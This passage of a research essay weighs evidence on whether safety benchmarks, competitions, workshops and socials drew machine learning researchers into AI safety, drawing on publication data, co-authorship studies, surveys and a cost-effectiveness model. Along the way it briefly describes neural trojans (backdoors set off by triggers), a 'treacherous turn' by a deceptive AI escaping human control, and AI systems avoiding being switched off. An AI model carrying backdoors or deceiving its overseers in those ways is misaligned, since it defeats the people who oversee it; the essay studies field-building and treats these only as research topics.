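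Several readers with experience of safety research thought the 80% discount was too small. One thought the argument had about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but guessed that the dedicated field did 70% of the work by value. This reader's reasons were that alignment needs focused attention and that people pursuing other goals rarely solve its central problems. Another agreed about the past but expected academia and industry to do much more in future. A third pointed out that most causes get indirect help, so counting it should lower safety's priority only if safety gets more of it than other causes do. This reader thought counting indirect help probably did make safety look less neglected relative to climate change, for example.

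A fourth reader thought the estimate had missed commercial work. He was helping bring AI models into hospital radiology clinics, where unfamiliar images were such a problem that his team had to build additional models to catch them. Companies like his had reason to work on OOD detection even without a published benchmark.

Most of these replies concern how useful the work of adjacent academics is, but the number of these academics matters more for the recruitment claim. If 1% of 84,000 academics each led one paper a year that a classifier labeled as safety research, they would produce 840 papers, slightly more than all the papers without a detected tie in 2026. A modest shift in how existing researchers describe their work, or in which models they test it on, could in principle account for all of those papers, though nobody has shown that it does.

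### Universities, companies and co-authors

ETO counts the institutions behind its much broader class of safety articles. From 2019 to 2024, the leaders were:

| Institution | Safety articles |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 |
| Stanford University | 445 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 |

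None of the ten most productive institutions was set up to work on AI safety. Microsoft had 326 articles, IBM 241, Amazon 194 and the car parts maker Robert Bosch 93. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most articles. This fits ETO's definition, which covers making AI work reliably in ordinary use. Bosch has long had reason to care about reliability because it sells braking systems.

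The work is also spread across many institutions. The ten leading ones account for at most about 8% of the roughly 56,000 safety articles implied by ETO's figures, even if joint articles are counted once for each institution, and for up to about 18% of the most cited articles. But big computer science departments lead most rankings of AI research, and ETO's list doesn't show whether a given professor at Carnegie Mellon was new to the subject.

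Co-authorship data give a closer view of individual researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected papers that matched safety or ethics keywords, then kept those that a language model classified as mainly about one of the two fields, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The safety keywords included "out-of-distribution" and "truthfulness", so the sample should contain some of the benchmark-framed work that the tracker lists under reliability.

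Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They classed each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then linked co-authors and measured how often the links stayed within one group. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers, and 83.1% of all collaborations stayed within a group.

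The overall figure is higher than both of its parts, but the three percentages are consistent if the calculation leaves out mixed authors. For every 100 collaborations between the two groups, the first two percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. So 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, are within a single group. Mixed authors are 51% of the people in the network, so the overall figure describes separation only among the more specialised half.

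The few connections between safety and ethics researchers depend on a small number of people. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Within five steps, 16.9% of these pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were randomly shuffled in the same network.

This is decent evidence of a gap between safety and ethics, but weak evidence about the gap between safety and the rest of machine learning, because the sample leaves out anyone who never wrote a safety or ethics paper. The network also excludes anyone with only one paper in it. This is standard, since a single paper reveals little about patterns of collaboration, but it removes 16,126 of the 20,690 authors. Among pure safety authors, it removes 8,401 of 9,634, or 87%. Most new recruits would be in this excluded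 group, along with students, occasional visitors and people who contributed one experiment to a large project.

As the 87% figure shows, most people who published on safety at these conferences did so only once in the period, so the number of committed safety researchers may not have grown as much as the number of papers. Some of the one-time authors will have first published on safety in 2025 and had no time for a second paper. Others had probably published on safety before 2020, when the sample begins, and only look new.

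*What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 co-authorship study by two doctoral students in social science, used a much smaller, hand-picked sample of 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students wanted the papers practitioners regard as the canon. They began with landmark papers, followed prominent researchers online, and checked their selection against four expert reading lists, including the references in a textbook by Hendrycks.

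Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each produced more papers than any other institution, but elite universities were more central to the network because the companies collaborated less with outsiders. Authors with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of the total, but over 60% of the quarter who most often linked others together. Most of them had moved in mid-career, rather than as students taking a first job in industry. Experienced researchers therefore do move between universities and companies, but these figures don't show whether they also changed research subject.

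Readers criticised the sample as too small and too selective. One said that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and guessed that including similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. The students conceded that universities might look central partly because such programmes draw mentors from them, or because participants list the university where they are studying. They had considered choosing papers by keyword but feared this would distort the results because the field is so fragmented. They planned to repeat the analysis on a larger sample.

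A larger sample of the same kind would not help much in showing whether benchmarks recruited mainstream researchers, because a canon compiled from safety reading lists will mostly contain people whom the safety community already recognises. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample of 1,780 safety papers has a similar limitation, because they gathered many of the papers from 35 chosen laboratories and individual researchers. Both collections could easily miss an image classification researcher who tried a safety benchmark and published at an ordinary conference.

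### Whose work the papers cite

Citations might show whether newcomers had at least read the appeals addressed to them, and CSET's citation map is one way to check. While looking for technical safety research, Toner and Acharya noticed a cluster of 1,268 papers about the risks and future of AI. They judged about 41% of the papers relevant to safety. The rest included work on the philosophy of intelligence, public attitudes to AI and general futurism.

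Its four most cited works are an odd mix. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book from 2005 that predicts machines will overtake human intelligence within decades, is far ahead of the others. *Concrete Problems* is second, although machine learning researchers wrote it for their peers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is third, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, which many people cite for its remark that perception is harder for machines than abstract reasoning, is fourth.

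"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) was the main paper before 2021 to urge machine learning researchers to work on safety, but it is in the same cluster as speculative books about the future, separate from the clusters on adversarial robustness. Its cluster had grown steadily since 2010 and did not grow faster after the paper appeared, while research on adversarial examples grew rapidly.

A citation cluster can't establish that robustness researchers had no interest in the safety agenda, because the computer assigns a paper according to the bulk of its citations. A paper on adversarial examples with 50 references, 40 of them to other papers on adversarial examples and one to *Concrete Problems*, would land in the adversarial cluster even if its authors chose their topic because of that one reference. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited *Concrete Problems* in their OOD baseline paper, yet most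 of their readers would have placed it with research on image classifiers.

The clusters are also fairly small. Toner and Acharya counted nearly 2,000 AI clusters containing 1.9 million papers, an average of about 950 each. Two papers can therefore be in different clusters and still be closely related. A reader of the 200-paper study put the number of works citing *Concrete Problems* at about 5,000, roughly four times the size of its cluster in 2021. The comparison is loose because the count is several years newer than the map, but many of those works are presumably in other clusters.

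The map better supports a weaker conclusion, that by 2021 research on adversarial examples rested mainly on its own technical literature and a researcher could contribute to it without engaging with writing about AI risk. We would expect this if the work had developed separately and safety researchers later claimed it. But Hendrycks also wanted recruits to be able to contribute this way, so the pattern is consistent with both relabelling and successful recruitment.

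A more direct test would measure what share of each year's papers on one problem, such as OOD detection, cites *Concrete Problems*, *Unsolved Problems* or the paper that introduced the leading benchmark. A rise among authors new to the problem, with no similar rise among established ones, would suggest that the appeal had reached newcomers. The test would still miss anyone who used the benchmark without knowing why it was built.

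### The missing author histories

No study appears to have traced what AI safety authors published before their first safety paper. This is the most important gap in the evidence on authorship, because entrants are by definition people who published on other topics first. The tracker, the headcount, ETO's list and the two co-authorship studies don't include those earlier publications.

Such a study is feasible, since others have done similar work on a much larger scale. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) linked people who posted computer science papers on arXiv to their publications elsewhere, using shared identifiers and a statistical model that compares publication histories. About three-quarters of those who first posted a computer science paper there between 2010 and 2024 had already published somewhere, most often in computer science. A researcher's first appearance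 in a safety database could likewise come after a long career, possibly on the same problem.

Their figures also show how much turnover is normal. About 309,000 people posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2025, and two-thirds of them had first done so after 2021. More than half of the authors active in 2021 posted nothing there in 2025. If two-thirds of the people writing truthfulness papers had arrived in the past four years, that would only match computer science as a whole and would not show that TruthfulQA had drawn them in. Any study of entrants to safety needs to compare them with entrants to other topics at the same conferences.

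Researchers' topics ordinarily shift somewhat over time. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) measured how much authors' mix of topics changed from one period to the next, on a scale where 0 means no change. The median was between about 0.25 and 0.30 in all five subfields, which the study describes as generally stable. Moves into benchmark-framed safety problems would have to be more frequent or more abrupt than this to count as evidence of recruitment.

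The choice of subject categories could decide the result. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compared language researchers who had moved away from their field's own conferences with those who had stayed. A standard database put 74% of the papers in a single category, "Artificial Intelligence", and by that measure both groups' interests seemed to have barely changed. With finer categories, those who had moved had changed topics more than those who had stayed. A database that coarse would miss a researcher's move from image classification to OOD detection, but if the categories were too fine, an open-set recognition researcher who adopted the term "OOD detection" would look like an entrant.

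An analyst could reasonably start with the tracker's public list of 2,328 papers and add the reliability papers it excludes from its safety class. For each author, the analyst could find the first paper on a safety problem and read a sample of earlier ones to see whether the author had changed subject or had only begun to describe similar work as safety. Checking earlier employers and acknowledgements would show who already had a tie to the safety ecosystem. The analyst could also follow the authors for a few years afterwards, since many in Roytburg and Miller's sample appear only once.

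There is some evidence that researchers change topic for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Transformer reports that demand for supervisors has pushed some academics who study language into mechanistic interpretability, a branch of interpretability that focuses on a model's detailed computations. It quotes a 2024 paper by two such researchers, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Interpretability is the tracker's largest safety subdomain and has no standard leaderboard, so students and grants may have brought in at least some of the authors the tracker counts as coming from outside.

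## Workshops, competitions and social events: attendance and later work

Events held to attract newcomers to AI safety are another source of evidence. Since 2022 the Center for AI Safety has helped run competitions, workshops and socials at the leading machine learning conferences to make safety an ordinary subject there. The Trojan Detection Challenge had a shared dataset, a score, a leaderboard and prizes, so it comes closest to directly testing the claim that benchmarks draw in mainstream researchers. Organisers have published a fair number of attendance figures, but the most detailed source on what participants did afterwards is a model based largely on guesses.

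### A model of three events

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes the model, which was built for the Center for AI Safety. It covers the Challenge, the ML Safety Social and the ML Safety Workshop, all connected with NeurIPS. The model measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. A year on a topic ten times as relevant counts as ten QARYs. A professor's year counts ten times as much as a research scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's year counts a tenth as much as a research scientist's.

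| Event | Cost | Cost per participant | Implied participants | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | about $300 | about 220 | 26 QARYs |
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | about $15 | about 350 | 150 QARYs |
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | about $200 | about 550 | 360 QARYs |

The participant numbers here are modelled estimates, calculated by dividing each event's budget by the cost per head. The model treats each event as if it had not yet happened, and its makers informally adjusted the formulas to fit survey answers. A reader who ran the published code got averages of 210, 310 and 590. The threshold for attendance was low, at more than five minutes at the social or one complete presentation at the workshop.

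In the same model, spending $500,000 on a year of trojan research by a talented scientist yields an estimated 84 QARYs, while a $5,200 social yields nearly twice as many for about 1% of the money.

### Two people's worth of change

A trojan is another name for a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The model's makers rated trojan research as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. They assumed that half of the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered the Challenge were already working on suitable trojan research, and that the other half worked on topics a tenth as relevant as adversarial robustness. Average relevance before the Challenge was therefore

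0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05

They then assumed that 2% of these people's research would shift to trojans for years afterwards. Half of that 2% would have been on trojans anyway, so the average rises only slightly:

0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 = 5.15

The net gain is one percentage point of research time. Across the 220 or so modelled participants, that would equal about two people changing topic completely. The makers' own figure would be even lower, because they assumed that engineers, a large share of the entrants, did not change topic.

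They were similarly cautious about the workshop. They did not expect people to write more relevant papers for it than they otherwise would have, and counted only a small effect on later work. They attributed this effect partly to the awards that the Center for AI Safety paid to authors who added an analysis of existential risk to their papers.

Such small shifts produce large benefits because the model applies them to hundreds of people for the rest of their careers. The reader who ran the code found that the social was assumed to raise the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.2574. Because many of the 310 modelled attendees were professors, the model counts them as about 680 scientists. Over 60 years, the benefit is

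680 × 0.0514 × 60 ≈ 2,100 QARYs

This matches the model's figure before its last adjustments for changes in productivity, people leaving AI, and a 20% annual discount on later research. These adjustments reduce the benefit to 150 QARYs, which is equivalent to counting a little over four years instead of the 60. If the effect of the evening wore off after a year, the benefit would be about 35 QARYs, and if nobody changed what they worked on, it would be zero.

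That reader was surprised that a social could produce about half a QARY per attendee. The code seemed to use a gain of 0.2 for each of 103 people, and it divided the total by 400 attendees although the modelled turnout was about 312. The reader asked where these numbers came from.

Another reader asked how the makers had estimated the number of "conversions". They replied that they had asked people with direct experience of the events what participants worked on before and after, then combined the answers with the Center for AI Safety's view of how relevant each topic was. The reader still couldn't tell why those people believed what they did. The makers also argued that conversions hardly affect the ranking of the three events, since the assumed effects differ by a factor of about two and the costs per participant by a factor of about 20. The reader replied that this holds only if the effects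 are similar, and that the ranking would change if workshops converted a hundred times as many people as socials. This seems right, and nothing in the model tests whether the effects are similar.

The model's makers called their assumptions "first-pass guesses" and wrote that most followed "a short moment of thought". They also noted that choosing between two plausible views of which topics are relevant could change the result more than a thousandfold. The model is therefore not evidence that the events changed anyone's research. It is more useful as a record of the beliefs of people close to the events, who thought that many of the Challenge's entrants were regulars and that very few of the rest would switch.

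### Entries in the Trojan Detection Challenge

The Challenge itself left better records. In the main track, entrants received a collection of neural networks and had to work out which contained trojans. Other tracks asked them to reconstruct a trojan's trigger, to predict what the trigger made the network do, or to plant trojans that detectors would miss. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 193 teams joined in 2022 and that 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions, so nearly two-thirds of the teams submitted nothing.

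CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), a listing on the website that hosted the competition, gives the registrations for each track.

| 2022 track | Registrations | 2023 track | Registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 175 | Detection, base model | 188 |
| Predicting the trojan's effect | 72 | Detection, large model | 121 |
| Evasive trojans | 66 | Red-teaming, base model | 179 |
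| Reconstructing the trigger | 53 | Red-teaming, large model | 128 |

A team could enter several tracks, so adding up the registrations for each track counts some teams more than once. In 2022, 193 teams made 366 registrations, nearly two each.

For 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a year-end newsletter, reports more than 125 teams and more than 3,400 submissions. One track alone had 188 registrations, so the 125 probably includes only teams that submitted something. If so, the number of active teams rose by nearly 80% in a year and submissions almost tripled, although the listed reward fell from $50,000 to $30,000.

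The benchmark may not account for all of this growth, because the subject also changed. The 2022 Challenge used image classifiers. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), the next one used large language models and added a red-teaming track. ChatGPT came out between the two competitions, so a researcher who entered in 2023 may have wanted a convenient test for a newly popular subject.

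The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) also offered entrants more than a score. It had a $50,000 prize pool, an invitation for first-place teams to co-write a paper and speak at NeurIPS, and $100 in computing credit for student teams that could not otherwise take part. On its website, the organizers explained why trojans might matter for catastrophic risk, describing them as the closest modern analogue to a "treacherous turn", in which a deceptive AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape human control. The effect of the benchmark on the number of entrants therefore can't be separated from that of the prize money, the chance to publish or the argument about risk.

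### Newcomers and regulars among the winners

Trojan detection already had its own researchers and competition. Mazeika and colleagues trace the first neural trojan attacks to papers from 2013 and 2017, and the US standards agency NIST had run a contest called TrojAI since 2019. Some entrants in 2022 were presumably already working in this field.

Seven teams took the 15 top-three places across the five tracks. One of them, PurdueRutgers, combined two trojan detectors that researchers at Purdue and Rutgers had developed in 2021 and 2022, so its members had very probably worked on trojan detection before. The team from Exness, an online trading company, looks more like a newcomer. It calculated simple statistics for each layer of a network and fed them to a simple model, an approach with little precedent in the field. The team won the detection track with an AUROC of 99.98%, compared with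 73.7% for the best existing detector the organisers tried.

Exness is a good example of how a public score lets an outsider win without knowing anyone in the field. But a trading company's engineers aren't necessarily mainstream machine learning researchers. Pavel Pleskov, who was probably a member of a winning team, also co-authored the organisers' companion paper on trojans that evade detectors. That is a small sign of further involvement, though the paper describes the attacks used in the Challenge rather than a new line of research.

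The high scores may also have shortened the time during which the Challenge could attract new researchers. Mazeika and colleagues report very high performance in four of the five tracks, while trigger reconstruction remained far from solved. A researcher who arrived a year later would have found little room for improvement on most of the 2022 tasks, as happened with some older tests for unfamiliar images.

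### Attendance at the socials

The socials had a lower entry requirement than any competition. *ML Safety NeurIPS Social* (Krueger, Lummis and Clymer, 2022) invited people "interested in or working on AI safety topics" and suggested that they might meet authors they had read or peers who had read their papers. The suggestion about peers is addressed to people who already publish in the area.

| Social | Attendance |
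|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | More than 150 at one time, or roughly 300 in all |
| NeurIPS 2023 | More than 200 at one time, or roughly 300 in all |
| ICML and ICLR 2024 | More than 200, apparently for the two together |
| ICLR 2025 | At least 150 expected |

The two figures for each 2023 event come from different accounts. Mazeika and Krueger's *ML Safety Social*, which announced a later event, gives the number of people in the room at the same time, while the Center for AI Safety gives the number who "showed up". Both could be right if people came and went. The 2024 figure is an estimate from the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). For 2025, Tamirisa and Bharathi's *ML Safety Social* bases its expected attendance on earlier turnouts of 150 to 300.

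Attendance at these events showed no obvious growth from 2023 to 2025, while the conference tracker's yearly count of safety papers rose from 101 to 744. The rooms may have been full, newer authors may have felt less need for a separate event once safety had become common at the conferences, or the socials may attract mostly the same few hundred people each time. Whatever the reason, turnout was a poor measure even of how many people were publishing on safety.

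The format has continued. NeurIPS (2025) advertised a December 2025 panel on the safety of AI agents, organised by the Center for AI Safety with the UK AI Security Institute and followed by discussion, drinks and snacks.

### Workshops

Taking part in a workshop requires more effort, since many participants submit a paper. The ML Safety Workshop took place online on 9 December 2022. It was one of 63 workshops that NeurIPS accepted from 106 proposals (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*), so it competed with many others for researchers' attention. Its announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, offered $100,000 in prizes, an unusually large sum. Half was for papers that discussed existential risk, which rewarded authors for engaging with arguments that *Unsolved Problems* had kept in the background.

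Several of its known participants had already worked on safety topics. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) lists Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh as speakers. Sharon Li had worked on OOD detection since the ODIN paper of 2017. Bo Li had co-written one of the early papers on trojan attacks that year, and also helped organise the Challenge. Organisers tend to invite established people to speak, so the people who submitted papers are better evidence of who took part than a panel is. The University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* names four of its researchers as winners for work on avoiding side effects, one of the five topics in *Concrete Problems*. At least one of them, Joar Skalse, was already a safety researcher, having co-written a widely read 2019 paper on how trained systems might acquire unintended goals.

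Two years later, the Center for AI Safety ran a NeurIPS workshop on the safety of AI agents, which received 51 submissions and accepted 34. That year it also opened SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for creating safety benchmarks, and 120 researchers had registered by December. If they submitted at the same rate as the Challenge's teams, fewer than half would submit anything.

Other organisations also tried to reach this audience, but without a benchmark. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, typically aims its workshops at machine learning researchers. *What’s New at FAR.AI* reports that 140 of them came to its alignment workshop in New Orleans immediately before NeurIPS. Both organisers would count anyone who attended that workshop and then a safety social during the conference.

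Workshops on related subjects had also existed for years. *Related Workshops*, a page from BANDS, a 2023 workshop on backdoors, lists eight held between 2017 and 2022 on security, adversarial robustness and trustworthy machine learning. One, at ICLR in 2021, had "security" and "safety" in its title. A researcher who had presented at one of these could have brought very similar work to a safety workshop in 2022, and its organisers could have taken them for a newcomer.

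The blogger boristhebrave (2025), in *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, guessed that the main conference had about half a dozen safety posters, or 0.1% of the total. The conference tracker classified 6.1% of that year's accepted papers as safety research across the three conferences it covers, which would mean several hundred at NeurIPS if its share was typical. He seems to have looked mainly under "Social Applications", whereas the tracker classified every abstract. Many of the papers it found may also not have looked like safety research to someone walking past.

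He found the workshops and side events much livelier, and spent a whole day at one on mechanistic interpretability, which has no standard leaderboard. He also praised a keynote by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who argued that AI might break society and that the audience should think carefully about their careers. Neither the interpretability event nor the keynote fits a strategy of recruiting people through benchmark scores alone.

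### What attendance can show about later work

Attendance shows interest at the time, but that interest may well predate the event, since people who already care about a subject are the most likely to spend an evening on it. Those who come out of curiosity may return to their usual work afterward, and changing topic takes much more effort than attending a talk. Entering a competition is somewhat better evidence because it requires work on the problem, but in the model the preparation took only about two weeks.

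The Center for AI Safety has counted later work for another of its programmes, a free computing cluster for safety researchers. By the end of 2024, the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers. In a 2023 survey, 70% of the laboratories that replied said their project would not have been possible at its current scale without it. These figures are more informative than a headcount. The papers show that the cluster helped researchers do more, but they don't show that it brought anyone into AI safety, because it is for people already working in the field.

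The model's makers recommended evaluating the events by comparing participants' publications before and after with those of a control group. For the Challenge, the control group could be the 123 teams that joined in 2022 but submitted nothing. For workshops, it could be researchers whose papers were rejected. Neither group is ideal, because the teams that submitted entries were probably more interested in trojans from the start, and rejected papers may come from less experienced researchers.

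A bigger problem is that the expected effect is small. Suppose that 5% of comparable researchers would take up trojan research within two years without any competition. Among 220 participants, that would be 11 people, and chance could easily make it 8 or 14. Two additional recruits, the most that the makers' assumptions imply, would be impossible to detect. A follow-up could still test a stronger claim. If the Challenge had persuaded a fifth of its participants to change topic, the roughly 44 recruits would be clear from their publication records.

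## What researchers say about why they chose their topics

Publication records can show that a researcher changed topic, but they rarely show why, and the most direct way to find out is to ask her. No survey appears to have asked researchers whether they moved because of a benchmark, so the existing surveys offer only indirect evidence. Their results are also easy to misread. A researcher may think safety is important and never work on it, or she may work, for unrelated reasons, on a problem that others call safety.

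### Support for safety research

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in autumn 2023 among authors from six leading venues. That survey was the third in a series that began in 2016. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey, sent mostly to NeurIPS authors.

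| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 17% | How much should AI safety research be prioritised, relative to today? | 68% said more or much more |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778, of whom 1,329 got this question | 15% | How much should society prioritise AI safety research, relative to today? | 70% said more or much more |
| Field | 111 | About 10% | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |

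In the 2016 survey, only 47% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but that survey defined safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, not at improving their capabilities. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues defined it more broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. One of their examples was robustness to "distributional shifts or adversarial inputs", which covers adversarial robustness and comes close to OOD detection. Some of the increase by 2019 may therefore be support for familiar research that the broader definition included. The change in definition can't explain all of the increase, because Grace and colleagues went back to the 2016 definition and still found 70%.

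That figure was only slightly higher than in the 2022 survey, which took place before ChatGPT came out. So most of these authors already wanted more safety research in 2022, when the conference tracker classed 1% of accepted papers as safety. The steep growth in papers from 2024 probably didn't come from researchers changing their minds about whether safety matters.

Respondents can also say that society should do more without changing their own work. Grace and colleagues asked three questions that bear more directly on the choice of a research topic, after summarising the alignment problem as the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it. A majority called it a very important problem (41%) or among the most important in the field (13%), and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems,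 so a researcher with these views has little reason to leave her current topic.

Field's respondents were similarly ambivalent. Although 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have held both views.

All three surveys had low response rates, and people who care about safety may be more likely to answer questions about it. Zhang and colleagues compared the people who answered their survey with a sample of those who didn't. A third of respondents were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of the sample, and respondents had fewer citations on average. The researchers did not compare the two groups' opinions about safety.

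### Working on safety and knowing its arguments

Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers to rate their familiarity with safety research from 0 to 4. Fifteen percent chose the top rating, "very familiar", which gave having worked on the topic as an example. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to a count of people who work on safety. If all of them had done such work, that would be about 80 people in this sample alone, in a year for which the tracker lists nine safety papers at three conferences.

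The definition probably explains most of that gap. It included adversarial inputs, so someone who had spent years defending image classifiers could truthfully choose "very familiar" in 2019, even if she had not thought of her work as safety research before the survey. The survey also came two years before *Unsolved Problems*, so these people were not recruited through Hendrycks's strategy.

Many machine learning researchers do not know the standard arguments about catastrophic risk. Field asked about four concepts from the safety literature and counted people as unfamiliar with a concept if they had at most heard of it. He found that 33% were unfamiliar with the alignment problem, 58% with scalable oversight and 63% with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. A researcher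 can improve an OOD detector without knowing any of this, so someone drawn into safety research by a benchmark might well be unfamiliar with these arguments too.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight that well, and the survey included ten safety researchers, who could account for much of the difference.

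Field then tested whether reading changes minds. Each participant read one of four short texts: an essay by Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The result gives some support to Hendrycks's view that arguments would not bring in many researchers. But none of the texts offered a technical problem to work on, so the experiment can't show that a benchmark would do better.

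### What interviewees said they would need

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates explained some of the arguments for worrying about advanced AI and asked what they thought. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Of the 55 people who said whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. The true share is probably lower, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested said they had other priorities and skills, would want to see the risks in current systems, or were not at the forefront of such research.

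This is probably the best support for the advocates of benchmarks in any of the interviews or surveys. A good benchmark gives a researcher a specific question, a demonstration of the problem in a current system, and a publishable result. Gates concluded that people who approach researchers should offer concrete projects close to the researchers' existing work. But this advice also suggests that most researchers who accept will not move far from that work, and it may be hard to tell whether they have taken up safety or only found a new use for the same skills.

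The interviews also show why we should be careful with what researchers say they might do. Gates contacted 86 of them five or six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 had done anything new at work as a result, which need not have meant a new research topic. None of the 12 had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment. (With so few people this could easily be chance. If interest made no difference, we would expect only one or two of the 13 to be among the 12.)

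Interest also seemed to be lower among computer vision researchers than in other subfields, though Gates warned that this part of the data was too messy to trust. The pattern, if real, fits the history of adversarial robustness and OOD detection, which developed largely in computer vision. Advocates could take it as evidence that benchmarks reached people whom the arguments did not, while sceptics could reply that these researchers were doing ordinary computer vision work and had not been drawn into safety.

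### A test of technical and philosophical readings

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns tested which introductions to AI safety appeal most to machine learning researchers. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates (2022) describes it as a small pilot study. Randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR went through eight essays and talks in a fixed order. Between 28 and 30 people rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

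| Overall preference | Author and subject | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, on different ways of thinking about future AI | 3 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, on what AI researchers think about the risks | 7 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | 2 |
| 4 | John Schulman, on common arguments about alignment | 8 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, on fears about AI | 1 |
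| 6 | Paul Christiano, on directions in alignment research | 6 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard with deep learning | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, on existential risk from AI that seeks power | 4 |

Gates and Burns concluded that the participants preferred material that was more technical, less philosophical and written for machine learning researchers, usually by other machine learning researchers. In written comments, participants often objected to philosophical approaches and to an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Anecdotally, the three lowest-ranked items were popular with effective altruists, whose movement has supplied much of the safety community's money and staff. Hendrycks had guessed much the same about academics' tastes a year earlier.

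The exact order of the ranking means little, because the top scores were close. A reader of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* compared the two best-liked items, which scored 5.7 and 5.4, and found that a difference this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. The gap between the top and the bottom is more convincing, but the three lowest-ranked items appeared consecutively in the middle of the reading order. Three long arguments in a row might have been wearing, although participants liked the next talk much better, so they did not simply get tired. The study also didn't hide the authors' names, so some of the preference for technical writing may be a preference for well-known machine learning researchers.

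A more serious problem is that researchers can like a text without being persuaded by it. In the discussion of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, one reader pointed out that Steinhardt's essays hardly mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, which left less to dislike. This reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy them and carry on with her career unaffected. But Gates's own talk, which was about alignment and existential risk throughout, came second. This suggests that researchers will listen to the subject when it is presented through evidence about their colleagues' opinions, though the participants knew that Gates was running the study and had yet to pay them, which may have influenced their ratings.

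Gates and Burns's study is decent evidence that technical framing gets a warmer reception than philosophical argument. But they did not ask whether any of the readings had changed participants' minds or research plans, and nobody seems to have tested whether technical framing gets more people to change topic. The study also did not include a benchmark or *Unsolved Problems*, which another reader suggested trying.

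### Benchmarks as convenient work

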